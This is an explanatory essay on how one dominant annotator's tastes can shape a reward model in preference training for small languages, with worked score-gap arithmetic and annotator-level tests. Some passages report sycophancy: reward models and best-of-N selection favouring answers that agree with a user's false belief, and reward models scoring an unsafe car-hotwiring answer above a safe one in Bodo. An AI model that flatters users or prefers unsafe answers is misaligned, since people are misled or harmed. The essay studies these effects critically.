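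The result also depends on starting with an evenly balanced model. If the model wrote *ímeil* 99 times out of 100 before training, the same gap would leave it using the coined word about 88% of the time. But the starting model may instead lean the same way as A. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) traces the near-total loss of minority preferences to starting models that already favour one answer by 99% to 1%. The illustration also uses a β of 0.1, which is at the gentle end of the usual range, so the effect could be stronger in practice.

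Experiments support the predicted direction of the effect, though not its exact size. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. They scored these answers with publicly available reward models, and the agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. They then had a language model write N answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As N grew, agreement with the user became more common on the questions where agreeing answers had scored higher, and less common on the others.

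Choosing the best of N answers can suppress the borrowed word even more than the formula for tuning does. If ten otherwise equally good candidates are each equally likely to use either word for email, the borrowed word is chosen only when all ten use it, which happens once in 1,024 times. A pooled preference of 51% would have the same effect as one of 90%. Real candidates differ in other ways too, and a better explanation will often outweigh the choice of word.

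Amplification is welcome when disagreement comes from mistakes. If annotators choose the correct adjective endings 80% of the time, the model shouldn't get them wrong the other 20%. Slocum and colleagues note that annotators disagree on 37% of comparisons in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, and that much of this is probably random noise. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, lets developers reduce the amplification, and at one setting it reproduces the proportions in the labels. With the seven annotators' labels, the model would then use the coined word 66% of the time. That is far better than 99.9% if speakers are divided, but A would still have supplied most of the labels behind that 66%.

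### When annotators write their own prompts

So far A's taste has affected every answer equally. It can also affect some subjects more than others, because in many projects the person who judges the answers also wrote the prompt. OpenAI's Icelandic volunteers and Anthropic's paid workers both did this.

Suppose A writes all the prompts about work and official business, and the other six write about everyday life. A reward model that can tell these topics apart can fit both sets of labels without compromise, with a gap of +2.20 for the coined word on A's prompts and −0.85 on the others. It would then favour coined words in formal writing and borrowed ones in casual chat. Nothing in the data shows that the other six would want the coined word in a formal letter, even though the result looks like a sensible style rule. The model needs only the topic to learn this pattern, and whether it can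 also recognise an individual annotator from the text would have to be tested separately.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, describe this as confounding, because the annotator's identity, a hidden factor, influences both the question and the judgement. In their example, medical experts ask about specialised topics, receive answers full of technical terms, and prefer such answers because of their training. A reward model trained on these experts' labels has no data on whether other people would like technical answers to the same questions.

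Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested the effect on Anthropic's data, in which annotators judged answers to ordinary requests for helpfulness and answers to prompts designed to provoke harmful behaviour for harmlessness. They used a version to which Siththaranjan and colleagues had added synthetic labels, applying each standard to the other kind of prompt. From this version they built training sets of 30,000 examples in which the original pairing of standard and prompt held between 50% and 100% of the time. At 50% the standard is unrelated to the kind of prompt, and at 100% each standard appears with only one kind.

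| Prompt type matches the standard | Accuracy on matching test pairs | Accuracy on mismatched test pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 60.9% | 60.0% |
| 70% | 62.5% | 58.4% |
| 90% | 64.2% | 55.9% |
| 100% | 64.1% | 54.9% |

These results are for the simplest of three reward models, and guessing would score 50%. As the link grew stronger, the model did better on familiar combinations and worse on unfamiliar ones. A builder who tested only on new pairs from the same annotators would see accuracy rise by about three points and could easily mistake this for progress.

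The most elaborate of the three models had an extra training objective, meant to stop it from using the type of prompt as a clue to the standard. This helped when there was some overlap. At 90%, the model reached 58.9% on the mismatched pairs, three points above the simplest model. At 100%, it fell to 53.5%, slightly below the simplest model, because no training example showed how either standard applied to the other type of prompt, and changes to the model could not make up for that missing data.

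The experiment is cleaner than a real project would be. Its two standards are much further apart than most people's tastes, and the reward models received a label identifying which standard applied, which a pooled fit never receives. In a small language, however, topic and annotator can easily become completely confounded, since only one volunteer may be willing to write about law or fishing.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that sycophancy will be worse when the same person writes the prompt and labels the answers. An annotator who holds a false belief may reveal it in the prompt and then prefer the answer that confirms it. If the conjecture is right, A's factual mistakes could enter the reward along with A's tastes, in the subjects A writes about most.

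### Slight leans in real preference data

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) traced how patterns in real training labels carried over into the models trained on them. They studied five features of answers: length, list-like structure, technical jargon, flattering agreement with the user, and vagueness. The labels came from Skywork, a collection of English preference datasets used to train many of the best open reward models.

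In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, annotators chose the structured answer 65.5% of the time when only one answer had a list or similar formatting. They chose the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when the other had none. By the log-odds formula, these preferences correspond to score gaps of 0.64 and 0.18. The formatting gap is almost the same size as the one A produced for the coined word.

Such counts cannot show that people like lists for their own sake, because the structured answers may also have been better in other ways. To isolate each feature, the researchers used a language model to rewrite answers to strengthen that feature while keeping the rest roughly the same. They made 100 pairs for each feature, asked three people to judge each pair, and compared the majority choice with those of four reward models trained on the Skywork data and three commercial language models acting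 as judges.

The models' choices differed from the human majority's in 39.4% of cases. Across the five features, people were, if anything, slightly less likely to choose the response with more of a feature (a correlation of −0.12), while a reward model tended to score it higher (+0.36).

Results for individual features vary widely around the average. The models picked the structured answer in 89.5% of the pairs, but people also liked structured answers, and the reward models disagreed with them on only about 15% of pairs. Jargon is more worrying because the reward models went against the human majority on more than half of the pairs, even though the training labels leaned towards jargon only slightly.

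Part of the increase comes from turning a score into a choice. A reward model that had learned the 54.4% preference for jargon perfectly would give jargon an advantage of only 0.18 points, but it would pick the jargon in every pair that was otherwise equal. So the reward model could produce these results without exaggerating the preference in the labels. Whether it exaggerated hardly matters to a user, because later training also moves towards whichever answer scores higher.

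Bharadwaj and colleagues then took pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, had GPT-4o add the feature to the rejected answer, and trained the reward models further on these edited pairs. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. It fell by 17.1 points for jargon and 22.8 for vagueness, and the models' scores on a general benchmark barely changed. But disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery, because the edited pairs pushed the models too far the other way.

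That is good evidence that a consistent pattern in the labels can change one taste in a reward model while leaving its general ability intact. An annotator who follows a firm rule produces a similar pattern, in which the preferred response nearly always has the same feature. Each label would probably have a weaker effect, since ordinary pairs of responses differ in many ways at once. The experiment used short English exchanges and data from many annotators, so it supports the claim that patterns in labels carry over into the reward, but it doesn't show what effect one dominant annotator would have in a small language.

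### Do English preferences swamp a small language's labels?

A large developer usually trains one reward model on many languages together. If 5,000 Icelandic labels go into a mix of 500,000, they make up 1% of it, and A supplies 0.6%. One might reasonably expect the English labels to determine what the model learns and A's habits to disappear.

For features that all languages share, this is probably right. Suppose annotators in the rest of the mix pick the longer answer 60% of the time, while the Icelandic pool picks it only 20% of the time. If the reward model treats length the same way in every language, the Icelandic labels lower the overall preference for length from 60% to 59.6%, and A's impatience with long answers would have no visible effect.

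The choice between *tölvupóstur* and *ímeil* is different because it never appears in English pairs. Only mixed pairs affect a score gap, and here they are all in Icelandic, so A still supplies 60% of the labels that affect the gap, however many English labels the data contains. The same is true of other choices between native and borrowed words, of regional forms, and of polite forms of address that English lacks.

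English labels could still have an indirect effect. A reward model might represent the coined word as formal and the borrowed one as casual, and its training data will include many English pairs that differ in formality. The size of this effect depends on how well preferences transfer between languages.

Reward models carry over fairly well between languages with plenty of text. *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* (2025) builds on earlier findings that reward models trained only on English preferences can also judge answers in other languages. *CroCo* (2026) reports that two newer models outperform earlier ones at picking the better answer in a benchmark translated into more than 20 languages. But the gains can be modest. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) transferred preferences about English Reddit answers to machine-translated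 versions, and its method raised accuracy from 57% to 63% in Korean, 62% to 68% in Thai and 59% to 62% in Chinese.

But translated benchmarks are a limited test of the objection. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) describes how professionals translated the pairs in one widely used benchmark and people then checked that the meaning stayed the same in every language. The correct answer in each language is therefore the one that was correct in English. A high score means that English preferences have carried over, but not necessarily that the language's speakers share them.

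Even English preferences about safety do not carry over to some smaller languages. In *RELIC*, Ghosal, Singh and colleagues (2025) gave a reward model the question "Can you teach me to hotwire cars?" with a safe and an unsafe answer. The safe answer scored higher in English and Hindi, but in Bodo, a much smaller language of north-eastern India, the unsafe answer scored −2.45 and the safe one −3.64. By the Bradley–Terry formula, that gap gives the unsafe answer a 77% chance of being preferred.

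Ghosal and colleagues translated three English preference datasets into Bodo, Santali, Manipuri and Odia and tested two reward models on them. Accuracy ranged from 44% to 63%, and the average over all 24 combinations of dataset, language and model was about 53%, barely better than guessing. When a reward model has learned so little from English preferences that carries over to a language, those preferences can hardly outweigh the local labels.

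RELIC improves these scores without retraining the reward model. It selects eight judged examples from related, better-resourced languages such as Hindi and Bengali and adds them to the reward model's input. In Santali, this raised one model's accuracy on safety questions from 43.8% to 67.9%. Evidently, a few well-chosen examples can have a large effect when the model has little other information. A few thousand labels from A may not have as large an effect, because RELIC searches for the examples that help most, while A would label whatever A had time for.

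*GRPO Beyond English* (2026) found a similar pattern in reinforcement learning for reasoning, which does not use a preference reward model. Training in one language helped a lot in other languages with large or medium amounts of text. Swahili and Telugu benefited less from training in other languages and more from data in the language itself. So local data seem to matter most in the languages where local annotators are hardest to find.

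The objection also assumes that the local labels go into one large mix. A university or small company is more likely to take an existing open model and tune it on its own preference pairs. In that last stage, Icelandic labels might make up all the training data, and A would have supplied 60% of it. The starting model would still reflect English preferences from earlier training, but English labels would no longer offset A's in the loss.

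None of these experiments varies one person's share of a small language's labels and then compares the tuned model with what other speakers want. Ghosal and colleagues come closest in their choice of languages, but their labels are translated English preferences, so the labels don't reflect any Bodo annotator's taste. It is therefore uncertain how much of A's +0.66 a real reward model would learn from a few thousand pairs. In Icelandic, it could learn most of that gap, since current models have already learned both words and how people use them. In Bodo, a model that can barely distinguish safe answers from unsafe ones might miss A's taste in vocabulary and learn something cruder from the same labels, such as a preference for long answers.

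## Testing whether a model has learned its annotators

A builder who records who gave each label can check whether a trained model has learned individual people's habits. Most of the tests come from *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019). It describes experiments with BERT, a small language model that was close to the state of the art at the time, on three English datasets for which paid workers wrote the text. For OpenBookQA, workers wrote multiple-choice questions based on a scientific fact. For CommonsenseQA, they wrote questions linking two everyday concepts. For MNLI, they read a sentence and wrote another that followed from it, contradicted it or did neither, and the model had to classify the relationship.

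Annotators who write whole sentences leave far more of a trace in the data than those who pick one of two ready-made answers, so the tests need some changes to work on preference pairs, and the effects will usually be smaller. No one appears to have directly rerun the whole set of tests on preference pairs with a current language model, though several papers from 2025 and 2026 include something close to one of them.

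### Giving the model the annotator's identity

Geva and colleagues trained BERT twice on each of three datasets, once with the examples unchanged and once with each example preceded by the ID of the worker who wrote it. With the ID, accuracy rose from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA, from 53.6% to 55.3% on CommonsenseQA and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MNLI. The CommonsenseQA gain could be due to chance (p = 0.12), but the other two probably aren't. The right answer to a question shouldn't depend on who wrote it, so if the ID helps, some workers must have had habits that helped the model predict their answers.

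For preference pairs, a builder would train the reward model twice on the same data, once with and once without a tag such as "annotator 3" in front of each prompt, and test both versions on new pairs labeled by the same annotators. The tag has to be able to change which features earn a high score, because a tag that only shifts both answers' scores equally cancels out of the Bradley–Terry formula.

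In the seven-person example, annotator A picks the coined word for email in 90% of the pairs that differ in it, and the other six pick it in 30%. The pooled reward model always ranks the coined word higher, so it agrees with 66% of these labels. A tagged model can rank the coined word higher for A and the borrowed word higher for everyone else, so it can agree with 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 70% = 82%. This 16-point gain is large, but if one test pair in 20 differs in this word, accuracy on the whole test set rises by only 0.8 points, which a builder could easily dismiss as noise.

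In *CoPL* (2025), an ordinary reward model scored 74.5% on pairs where two groups of users agreed and 49.9% on pairs where they disagreed. A model that gives each answer a single score can match only one group's preference on each disputed pair. An overall average can hide this gap, so a builder should compare the tagged and untagged models separately on the pairs where people are likely to differ.

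Two models can also have the same accuracy even when one predicts preferences better. Suppose A picks the coined word 90% of the time and the others pick it 60% of the time. The tagged and pooled models both rank the coined word higher for everybody, and both agree with 78% of the labels. But the tagged model also captures how much stronger A's preference is, so its average loss on these pairs is 0.46, against 0.53 for the pooled model. Loss is therefore worth reporting alongside accuracy.

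The best recent evidence on people who judge texts without writing them comes from ratings rather than pairwise comparisons. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3 8B with the kind of scoring layer that reward models use. Their data were 147,297 ratings in which 2,614 people judged how intimate, offensive, polite, safe or positive English texts were. Adding the rater's ID to the input made the model much better at predicting that person's ratings of new texts. It also brought the predictions closer to the actual spread of ratings, mainly on the texts raters disagreed about most.

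Giving the model each rater's age, gender, race and education instead of an ID helped less, and mainly for raters whose combination of the four was unique. Orlikowski and colleagues conclude that the model was using these details as a substitute for the ID. This can mislead small projects. In a pool of seven raters, "a woman in her sixties with a degree" probably describes one person, so a model that seems to have learned what older women prefer may have learned only that one rater's preferences.

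If the tag makes no difference, that doesn't rule out annotator effects in the dataset. Orlikowski and colleagues mention a 2023 experiment by Fleisig, Abebe and Klein in which predictions were worse with IDs than with the text alone. More elaborate methods have also given inconsistent results on real preference pairs. In *LoRe*, Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) gave each person a separate weighting of a few shared reward functions. They tested this on Reddit TL;DR, in which hired workers compared two summaries of a Reddit post, and on PRISM, in which 1,500 people from 75 countries judged answers in their own conversations with language models. In *One Adapts to Any*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) later ran the same method on both datasets.

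| Accuracy on people in the training data | Pooled model | Personal weights |
|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, Bose and colleagues | 60.0% | 65.0% |
| TL;DR, Cai and colleagues | 67.8% | 68.1% |
| PRISM, Bose and colleagues | 64.0% | 71.0% |
| PRISM, Cai and colleagues | 64.3% | 63.0% |

On TL;DR, with 100 labels per person, most of the gain disappeared once the pooled model was better. On PRISM, the pooled models scored about the same, and the method with personal weights did much worse the second time. A builder who runs this test should tune both models with equal care and repeat the test several times before believing a gain of a few points.

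### Recognising people from their labels

A model may not need a tag if it can tell from the example itself who wrote it. To test this, Geva and colleagues trained BERT to identify each example's writer, choosing among the dataset's five most productive workers and "other". They report F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if the model finds most of a worker's examples and rarely credits that worker with someone else's. F1 was between 0.76 and 0.91 for the five CommonsenseQA workers and 0.8 for the most productive OpenBookQA worker, who wrote 24% of the questions, but below 0.5 for all five MNLI workers.

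With preference pairs, the classifier would read a prompt, both answers and the choice, and then guess the annotator. If annotators wrote their own prompts, as OpenAI's Icelandic volunteers did, the classifier could succeed just by recognizing the topics each one writes about, such as fishing. So the builder should also train a second classifier that sees the prompt and the two answers in random order, but not which answer the annotator chose. Only the first classifier's improvement over the second reflects the annotators' preferences.

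A single choice reveals little about who made it. In the seven-person example, someone who always guessed "A" would be right 60% of the time. If they also knew whether the annotator chose the coined word, they could tell whether it was A or someone else 82% of the time. But they couldn't use these pairs to tell the other six apart, because all six pick the coined word at the same rate. Classifying a batch of labels from one person works better. Over 20 such pairs, A would pick the coined word about 18 times and anyone else about six times.

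People who only label can still have recognisable habits. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) examines a dataset in which four annotators judged sentence pairs like MNLI's. One of them chose "neutral" most often and "entailment" least often, and another chose "contradiction" most often. Preference pairs have no such fixed categories, so the comparable habits are how often each person picks the longer answer, the one with a list, or the one with the coined word.

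However, this test shows only that people's labels differ, not that the reward model has learned one person's habits. To test for that, the builder needs to have everyone label the same new pairs, and then count how often the reward model agrees with each person. In the example, the pooled model would agree with A on 90% of the pairs that differ in the word for email, and with each of the others on only 30%.

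### Holding annotators out

The standard way to test whether a model works for new people is an annotator-disjoint split, in which nobody contributes to both the training set and the test set. Geva and colleagues made two kinds of split. One used everything written by a single worker from the top five as the test set, and the other used the work of five people who had each written little. They compared each result with accuracy on a random test set of the same size, so a negative number in the last two columns means the model did worse on people whose work was not in its training data.

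| Dataset | Workers | Written by the top five | One top-five worker held out | Five minor workers held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 84 | 53% | −13.5 to +8.2 points | −23.3 to −12.4 points |
| CommonsenseQA | 132 | 70% | −3.8 to +7.7 points | −9.5 to +6.5 points |
| MNLI | 380 | 22% | −3.0 to +4.6 points | −4.6 to +2.5 points |

The 23-point drop comes from about 44 questions, 0.8% of OpenBookQA, written by five people. It varied a lot between runs (a standard deviation of 7.8 points), so the exact figure is unreliable. But accuracy fell by more than 12 points for each of the five groups of minor OpenBookQA workers, which is hard to attribute to chance. Holding out the worker who wrote 24% of the questions lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points.

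Minor annotators matter more here, because the worry in a small language is that a model trained mostly on A's labels will work badly for everyone else. Suppose the builder holds out C, who supplied 250 of the 5,000 labels. The remaining labels still favour the coined word, so the reward model agrees with C on 30% of the pairs that differ in that word, compared with 66% agreement on a random test set. Holding out A instead leaves a model that favours the borrowed word and agrees with A only 10% of the time. This confirms that A is unlike the others, but nobody intends to release a model trained without A's labels.

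The split has to keep related comparisons together as well as separate annotators. If several people labelled the same pair, all their labels should go on the same side, or the model will be tested on a pair it has already seen with someone else's label. The same applies to the three pairs that come from a best-of-four choice. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes a more extreme case, in which OpenAI's contractors ranked between four and nine answers at a time and each ranking yielded between six and 36 comparisons. The comparisons from each ranking were so closely related that when OpenAI shuffled them all into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. OpenAI also kept the customers who wrote the training prompts separate from those who wrote the test prompts.

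### Why OpenAI's reward models worked for held-out contractors

The same paper reports an annotator-disjoint test on real preference labels, and the result looks much more reassuring than OpenBookQA's. OpenAI divided its labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth, repeating this until each group had been held out. The reward models predicted the choices of labellers in the training groups with 72.4 ± 0.4% accuracy and those of the held-out group with 69.6 ± 0.9%. Labellers agreed with each other only 72.6% of the time, so the models predicted a held-out labeller's choice nearly as well as another labeller's judgement would have.

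Part of the explanation must be that these labellers only judged answers for this test and didn't write them. But they were also an unusually coordinated team. OpenAI had chosen about 40 contractors by a screening test, trained them, given them detailed written instructions for each task and answered their questions in a shared chat room. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* says that the team was small so that the researchers could stay in close contact with contractors who worked on the task full-time. A labeller who was unsure whether to favour a correct answer or a well-written one could ask, and everyone would get the same reply. A volunteer working alone is more likely to make up their own rule.

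It's less clear how much the screening itself contributed. OpenAI also hired labellers from the same suppliers without screening them. They agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, more than the screened labellers did, and preferred the new models to GPT-3 about as often. That last result is weaker evidence than it may seem. The screened labellers preferred the largest new model to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and when one model is so much better, people with quite different tastes will still choose it.

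Coordination can also bias labels in a way that an annotator-disjoint split cannot detect. OpenAI's models sometimes hedged on simple questions with fairly clear answers, and the researchers suspected this was partly because they had told labellers to reward humility about what one knows. All five groups had the same instructions, so a model that had learned to hedge from four of them would also score well on the fifth. The 69.6% is therefore evidence that the reward models could predict the preferences of other contractors with the same training, but much weaker evidence that they could predict the public's.

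The groups were also large, with about eight people in each, so a single labeller's habits would hardly affect a group's average. The model trained on about 32 people at a time. With a pool of seven, the test would have to hold out one or two people at a time, and A would usually have supplied well over half the training labels.

Experiments on Reddit TL;DR suggest that equal contributions may be enough to keep a model from learning its annotators, at least within one workforce. Cai and colleagues took 40 workers, trained a pooled model on 100 labels from each of 20 of them, and tested it on new pairs from all 40. Accuracy was 67.8% both for the workers in the training data and for those outside it. With 150 labels each, it was 68.1% and 68.2%, respectively. Bose and colleagues ran a similar test and also found no drop. But the researchers capped everyone's contribution at the same number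 of labels, so the effective number of annotators was 20, compared with 2.5 in the seven-person example. Neither experiment shows how accuracy would change if one worker supplied 60% of the labels.

On PRISM, Bose and colleagues did find a drop in accuracy, from 64.0% for people in the training data to 61.0% for the others. An existing reward model that had not trained on either group scored 58.8% and 57.3%. So about half the drop was there before any training on these people's labels, perhaps because the second group happened to include people who were harder to predict. Any project can add this check with little extra work. If an outside model also does worse on the held-out people, the builder should subtract that model's drop before attributing the rest to the training data.

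*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) points out that PRISM's users do not share prompts, which is another problem with using the dataset to test taste. A model tested on a held-out user always faces unfamiliar prompts too, so a lower score could be due to either the new user or the new prompts.

### Moving a few labels back into training

A model may do badly on a held-out annotator because it has not learned that person's habits, or because that person's examples are hard. To tell which, Geva and colleagues moved 10%, 20% and then 30% of a held-out annotator's examples into the training set, in place of the same number of other examples. They then tested the model on the rest of that annotator's examples. If the examples were just hard, seeing some of them in training should make little difference.

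On OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, accuracy quickly rose by 10 to 20 points for all of the top five workers, including the OpenBookQA worker whose absence had lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points. That worker's questions were probably easier than average, which would have hidden that the model hadn't learned their style. A builder who used only the annotator-disjoint split would have missed this problem.

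On MNLI, moving examples back made hardly any difference. Geva and colleagues suggest this is because MNLI is much bigger, with 402,517 examples against 5,457 for OpenBookQA and 11,096 for CommonsenseQA, and because its annotators shared the work more evenly. Adding one more person's sentences helps a model less when it has already been trained on sentences from hundreds of people.

That is plausible, but the type of writing may matter too. MNLI's most productive worker wrote 9.6% of the dataset, almost 39,000 examples, yet BERT struggled to recognise any of the top five workers. The fifth most productive CommonsenseQA worker wrote a similar share of that dataset, 10.8%, and was easy to recognise. Perhaps MNLI's short replies to a given sentence leave less room for personal style. MNLI still had some annotator effects, since the worker's ID raised accuracy by 1.6 points. A few thousand preference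 pairs dominated by one or two people resemble OpenBookQA much more than MNLI.

For preference pairs, this test works well on a dominant annotator. Suppose the builder holds out A, trains on the other six people's 2,000 labels, and then replaces some of those with A's. With none of A's labels in training, the score gap for the coined word is −0.85. It is −0.45 with 10% of A's labels, −0.08 with 20% and +0.28 with 30%. The model's agreement with A's remaining labels on these pairs jumps from 10% to 90% when the gap becomes positive.

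The same procedure gives a misleading result for a minor annotator. If the builder holds out C and then moves 30% of C's labels into training, that adds only 75 labels to a set that A dominates. The gap goes from +0.75 to +0.72, and the model still agrees with C just 30% of the time. C's labels are as consistent as anyone else's, but A's outweigh them, so the low agreement doesn't show that C's labels are erratic. BERT could adapt to a few examples because the writing often indicated who had written the question. A pooled reward model lacks that information if C only chose between answers.

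For the test to work for C, the model needs a part that only C's labels can change, such as a tag or the personal weights that Bose and colleagues use. They keep the shared reward functions fixed and fit only the new person's weights to a few of that person's choices. In their experiments, accuracy on new people rose steadily as they used more of these examples. If accuracy rises for C, C has a consistent preference that the pooled model has missed.

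### Refitting without one person

The tests so far measure how well a model predicts people. A builder can directly measure how much each annotator has changed the model with leave-one-annotator-out refitting. The builder removes one person's labels, retrains the reward model from the same starting point, and compares its scores with those of the model trained on all the labels.

In the seven-person example, the gap after each removal is again the log-odds of the average preference in the labels that remain.

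| Labels removed | Labels left | Preference for the coined word | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5,000 | 66% | +0.66 |
| A's | 2,000 | 30% | −0.85 |
| B's | 4,250 | 72% | +0.96 |
| C's (or any one of D to G's) | 4,750 | 68% | +0.75 |

Only removing A reverses the preference. If β is 0.1 and the starting model uses both words equally often, removing A would shift the language model from preferring *tölvupóstur* by 760 to 1 to preferring *ímeil* by about 4,800 to 1. If A had shared the other annotators' taste, removing A would not have changed the gap.

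Removing A also removes 60% of the training data, and a real reward model trained on less data will differ somewhat anyway. For comparison, the builder should therefore train another model with 3,000 randomly chosen labels removed instead, which in this example would leave the gap close to +0.66. The builder should also repeat each fit, because training the same model twice can give slightly different scores. OpenAI used three random starting points for its held-out test, and Geva and colleagues repeated theirs three to nine times.

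The comparison should use a fixed set of test pairs that differ in one feature, such as word choice, length or formality, because overall accuracy could stay the same even if the model reversed its preference on all the pairs about email. Seven refits need not take much compute. The pooled model in Bose and colleagues' experiments keeps an existing reward model frozen and trains only one linear layer on top of it, which even a small project can do many times.

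Removing one annotator at a time can miss the effect of a taste that several annotators share. Suppose B also picks the coined word 90% of the time. The full fit then has a gap of +1.10. Removing A lowers it to +0.10 and removing B lowers it to +0.96, so neither removal changes the sign, but removing both lowers it to −0.85. If two annotators are colleagues, relatives or members of the same language society, the builder should try leaving them out together.

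A quicker method avoids refitting, but it fails for annotators who supply a large share of the data, where it would be most useful. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) studies whether removing a small fraction of people's votes, such as 1%, can change the order in which a Bradley–Terry model ranks language models. It estimates the effect of a removal with a first-order Taylor expansion, which assumes that scores change linearly as labels lose weight. For C's labels, this estimate is +0.74, very close to the true +0.75. For A's, it is +0.02, when the true gap is −0.85. The estimate is fine for removing a few labels, but testing an annotator like A requires a full refit.

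Leave-one-annotator-out refitting measures how much each annotator influences the fitted model, and strong influence isn't necessarily a fault. A may be the only one of the seven who knows how Icelanders write official letters. The table doesn't show whether speakers in general have preferences closer to A's or to those of the other six.

### With two annotators, or only one

If A and B are the only annotators, the builder can still test whether they differ by checking whether a tag identifying the annotator improves predictions, or whether a classifier can distinguish A's labels from B's. Adding some of B's labels to the training data of a model trained on A's can also help show whether B's labels are hard to predict or B just has different preferences.

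With only two annotators, the annotator-disjoint split and leave-one-annotator-out refitting serve no purpose, because removing one person leaves no pool to compare them with. A model trained on A agrees with B on 30% of the pairs that differ in the word for email, and one trained on B agrees with A on 10%. Removing B's labels gives a gap of +2.20, which is A's own preference, and removing A's gives −0.85, which is B's. These numbers confirm that the two disagree, but they are not evidence that either is more typical of Icelanders. A third annotator who sided with B would be at least weak evidence that B is more typical.

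None of the tests work when there is only one annotator. The tag is the same on every pair, so it adds no information, and a classifier has only one name to choose from. Holding the annotator out or refitting without them leaves nothing to train on, and a few of their labels can't be added to other people's because there are no others. A model fitted only to these labels also can't separate the annotator's habits from the preferences that speakers share.

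An ordinary random split would still be possible, and the result would look excellent. If annotator A had supplied all the labels, the reward model would agree with 90% of the test labels on the word for email, compared with 66% for the seven-person pool. A model trained on the Aya Dataset's Zulu examples, which all came from one volunteer, could score very well on a random test set drawn from them, but the score would only measure how closely the model imitated that volunteer.

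## Telling taste, error and shortcut apart

One volunteer contributed 3,684 items to the Aya Dataset in English, Somali and Standard Arabic, which is more than the average language has in total. Each item should have paired a prompt with an answer, but this volunteer put an extract from a text in the prompt field and its continuation in the answer field. A model that imitates such items learns to continue text, which it could already do before training on any annotated data.

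Singh and colleagues attribute the mistake to volunteers' varying experience with AI. They suggest the contributor could have put an instruction such as "Complete the following partial extract of text:" before each extract. Because the mistake was so regular, the same edit could repair thousands of items, keeping the good Somali text without training the model on one person's misunderstanding.

The builder should correct errors, either by applying a rule or by asking the annotator to judge the items again. They should remove labels that come from a shortcut, because those labels record what a rule of thumb picks rather than what anyone prefers. They should keep labels that reflect an annotator's taste and weight them appropriately.

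In the seven-person example, annotator A picks the coined word for email in 90% of pairs, the others pick it in 30%, and the pooled score gap is +0.66. If A's choices reflect taste and the builder counts all seven people equally, the gap becomes −0.47. If they come from a shortcut and the builder discards them, it becomes −0.85. But A may have misread "use correct Icelandic" as a ban on borrowed words, and might pick the coined word only 60% of the time after a correction. The gap would then be −0.08, with A still supplying 60% of the labels. With β at 0.1 and a starting model that uses both words equally often, the tuned model would use the coined word 0.9% of the time if the builder counts everyone equally, 0.02% if the builder discards A's labels, and 31% if A relabels after the correction.

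### Six checks on an annotator

Unlike the tests described so far, five of the following six checks work even when there is only one annotator.

The builder can start by showing annotators some pairs twice. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* recommends repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between and preferably in a different session. It also recommends at least 15–20 repeats per person. For A, 5% of 3,000 labels is 150 repeats, which is plenty. For C, who supplied 250 labels, 5% is only 12 or 13, so the builder would need to repeat 8% to reach 20. Even 20 repeats give only a rough estimate of consistency, because someone who repeats their choice 80% of the time could easily do so on anything from 12 to 19 of the 20 pairs.

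Asking an annotator to rate the same item more than once shows whether they have a settled preference. In PRISM, one person saw a chatbot answer "Hello" with a greeting and an offer of help, and scored the exchange 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data* (2023) reports that 11 of 19 people who rated the safety of conversations contradicted themselves at least ten times, and one did so 3,199 times.

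Repeated pairs can also help explain why an annotator chooses one option a certain percentage of the time. If C is undecided and picks the coined word at random 30% of the time, C will make the same choice twice on only 58% of repeated pairs. But if C prefers the coined word in official letters and the borrowed one in chat, nearly all the repeats will match. The second pattern is a taste that a reward model could learn from the context.

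The next check is to repeat a pair with the two answers in the opposite order. Someone who always picks the answer on the left will seem consistent on ordinary repeats but reverse their choice on every swapped one. Someone who does this only when unsure, on 40% of pairs, will reverse their choice on about 40% of the swapped repeats and pick the left-hand answer about 70% of the time overall. If the software randomised the order and recorded it, the builder can detect this bias without any repeats, because chance would rarely move the left-hand share more than two points from 50% in 3,000 labels.

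To check for a preference for length, the builder counts how often each person picks the longer answer. No percentage proves a shortcut, since longer answers are often better. Aya's volunteers were more likely to approve of longer items (a correlation of 0.27), but they may have been right. Even if A picks the longer answer far more often than others do on similar pairs, the cause could be a taste, an error or a shortcut. Including a few pairs in which the longer answer only repeats itself can help distinguish a taste for detail from a shortcut, because someone who goes by length will still choose the longer answer, while someone who likes detail has no reason to.

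Time per item is weaker evidence, but software can record it automatically. Two 200-word answers take over a minute and a half to read at an ordinary pace, so a choice made after ten seconds can't come from reading both. It may still be a fair choice if one answer opens in the wrong language. A slow choice may only mean that the annotator was interrupted. Timing is more useful when combined with answer length. If annotator A picks the longer answer in 90% of quick decisions and 60% of slow ones, A probably falls back on length when in a hurry. A similar share at every speed would fit a taste for longer answers or a misreading better.

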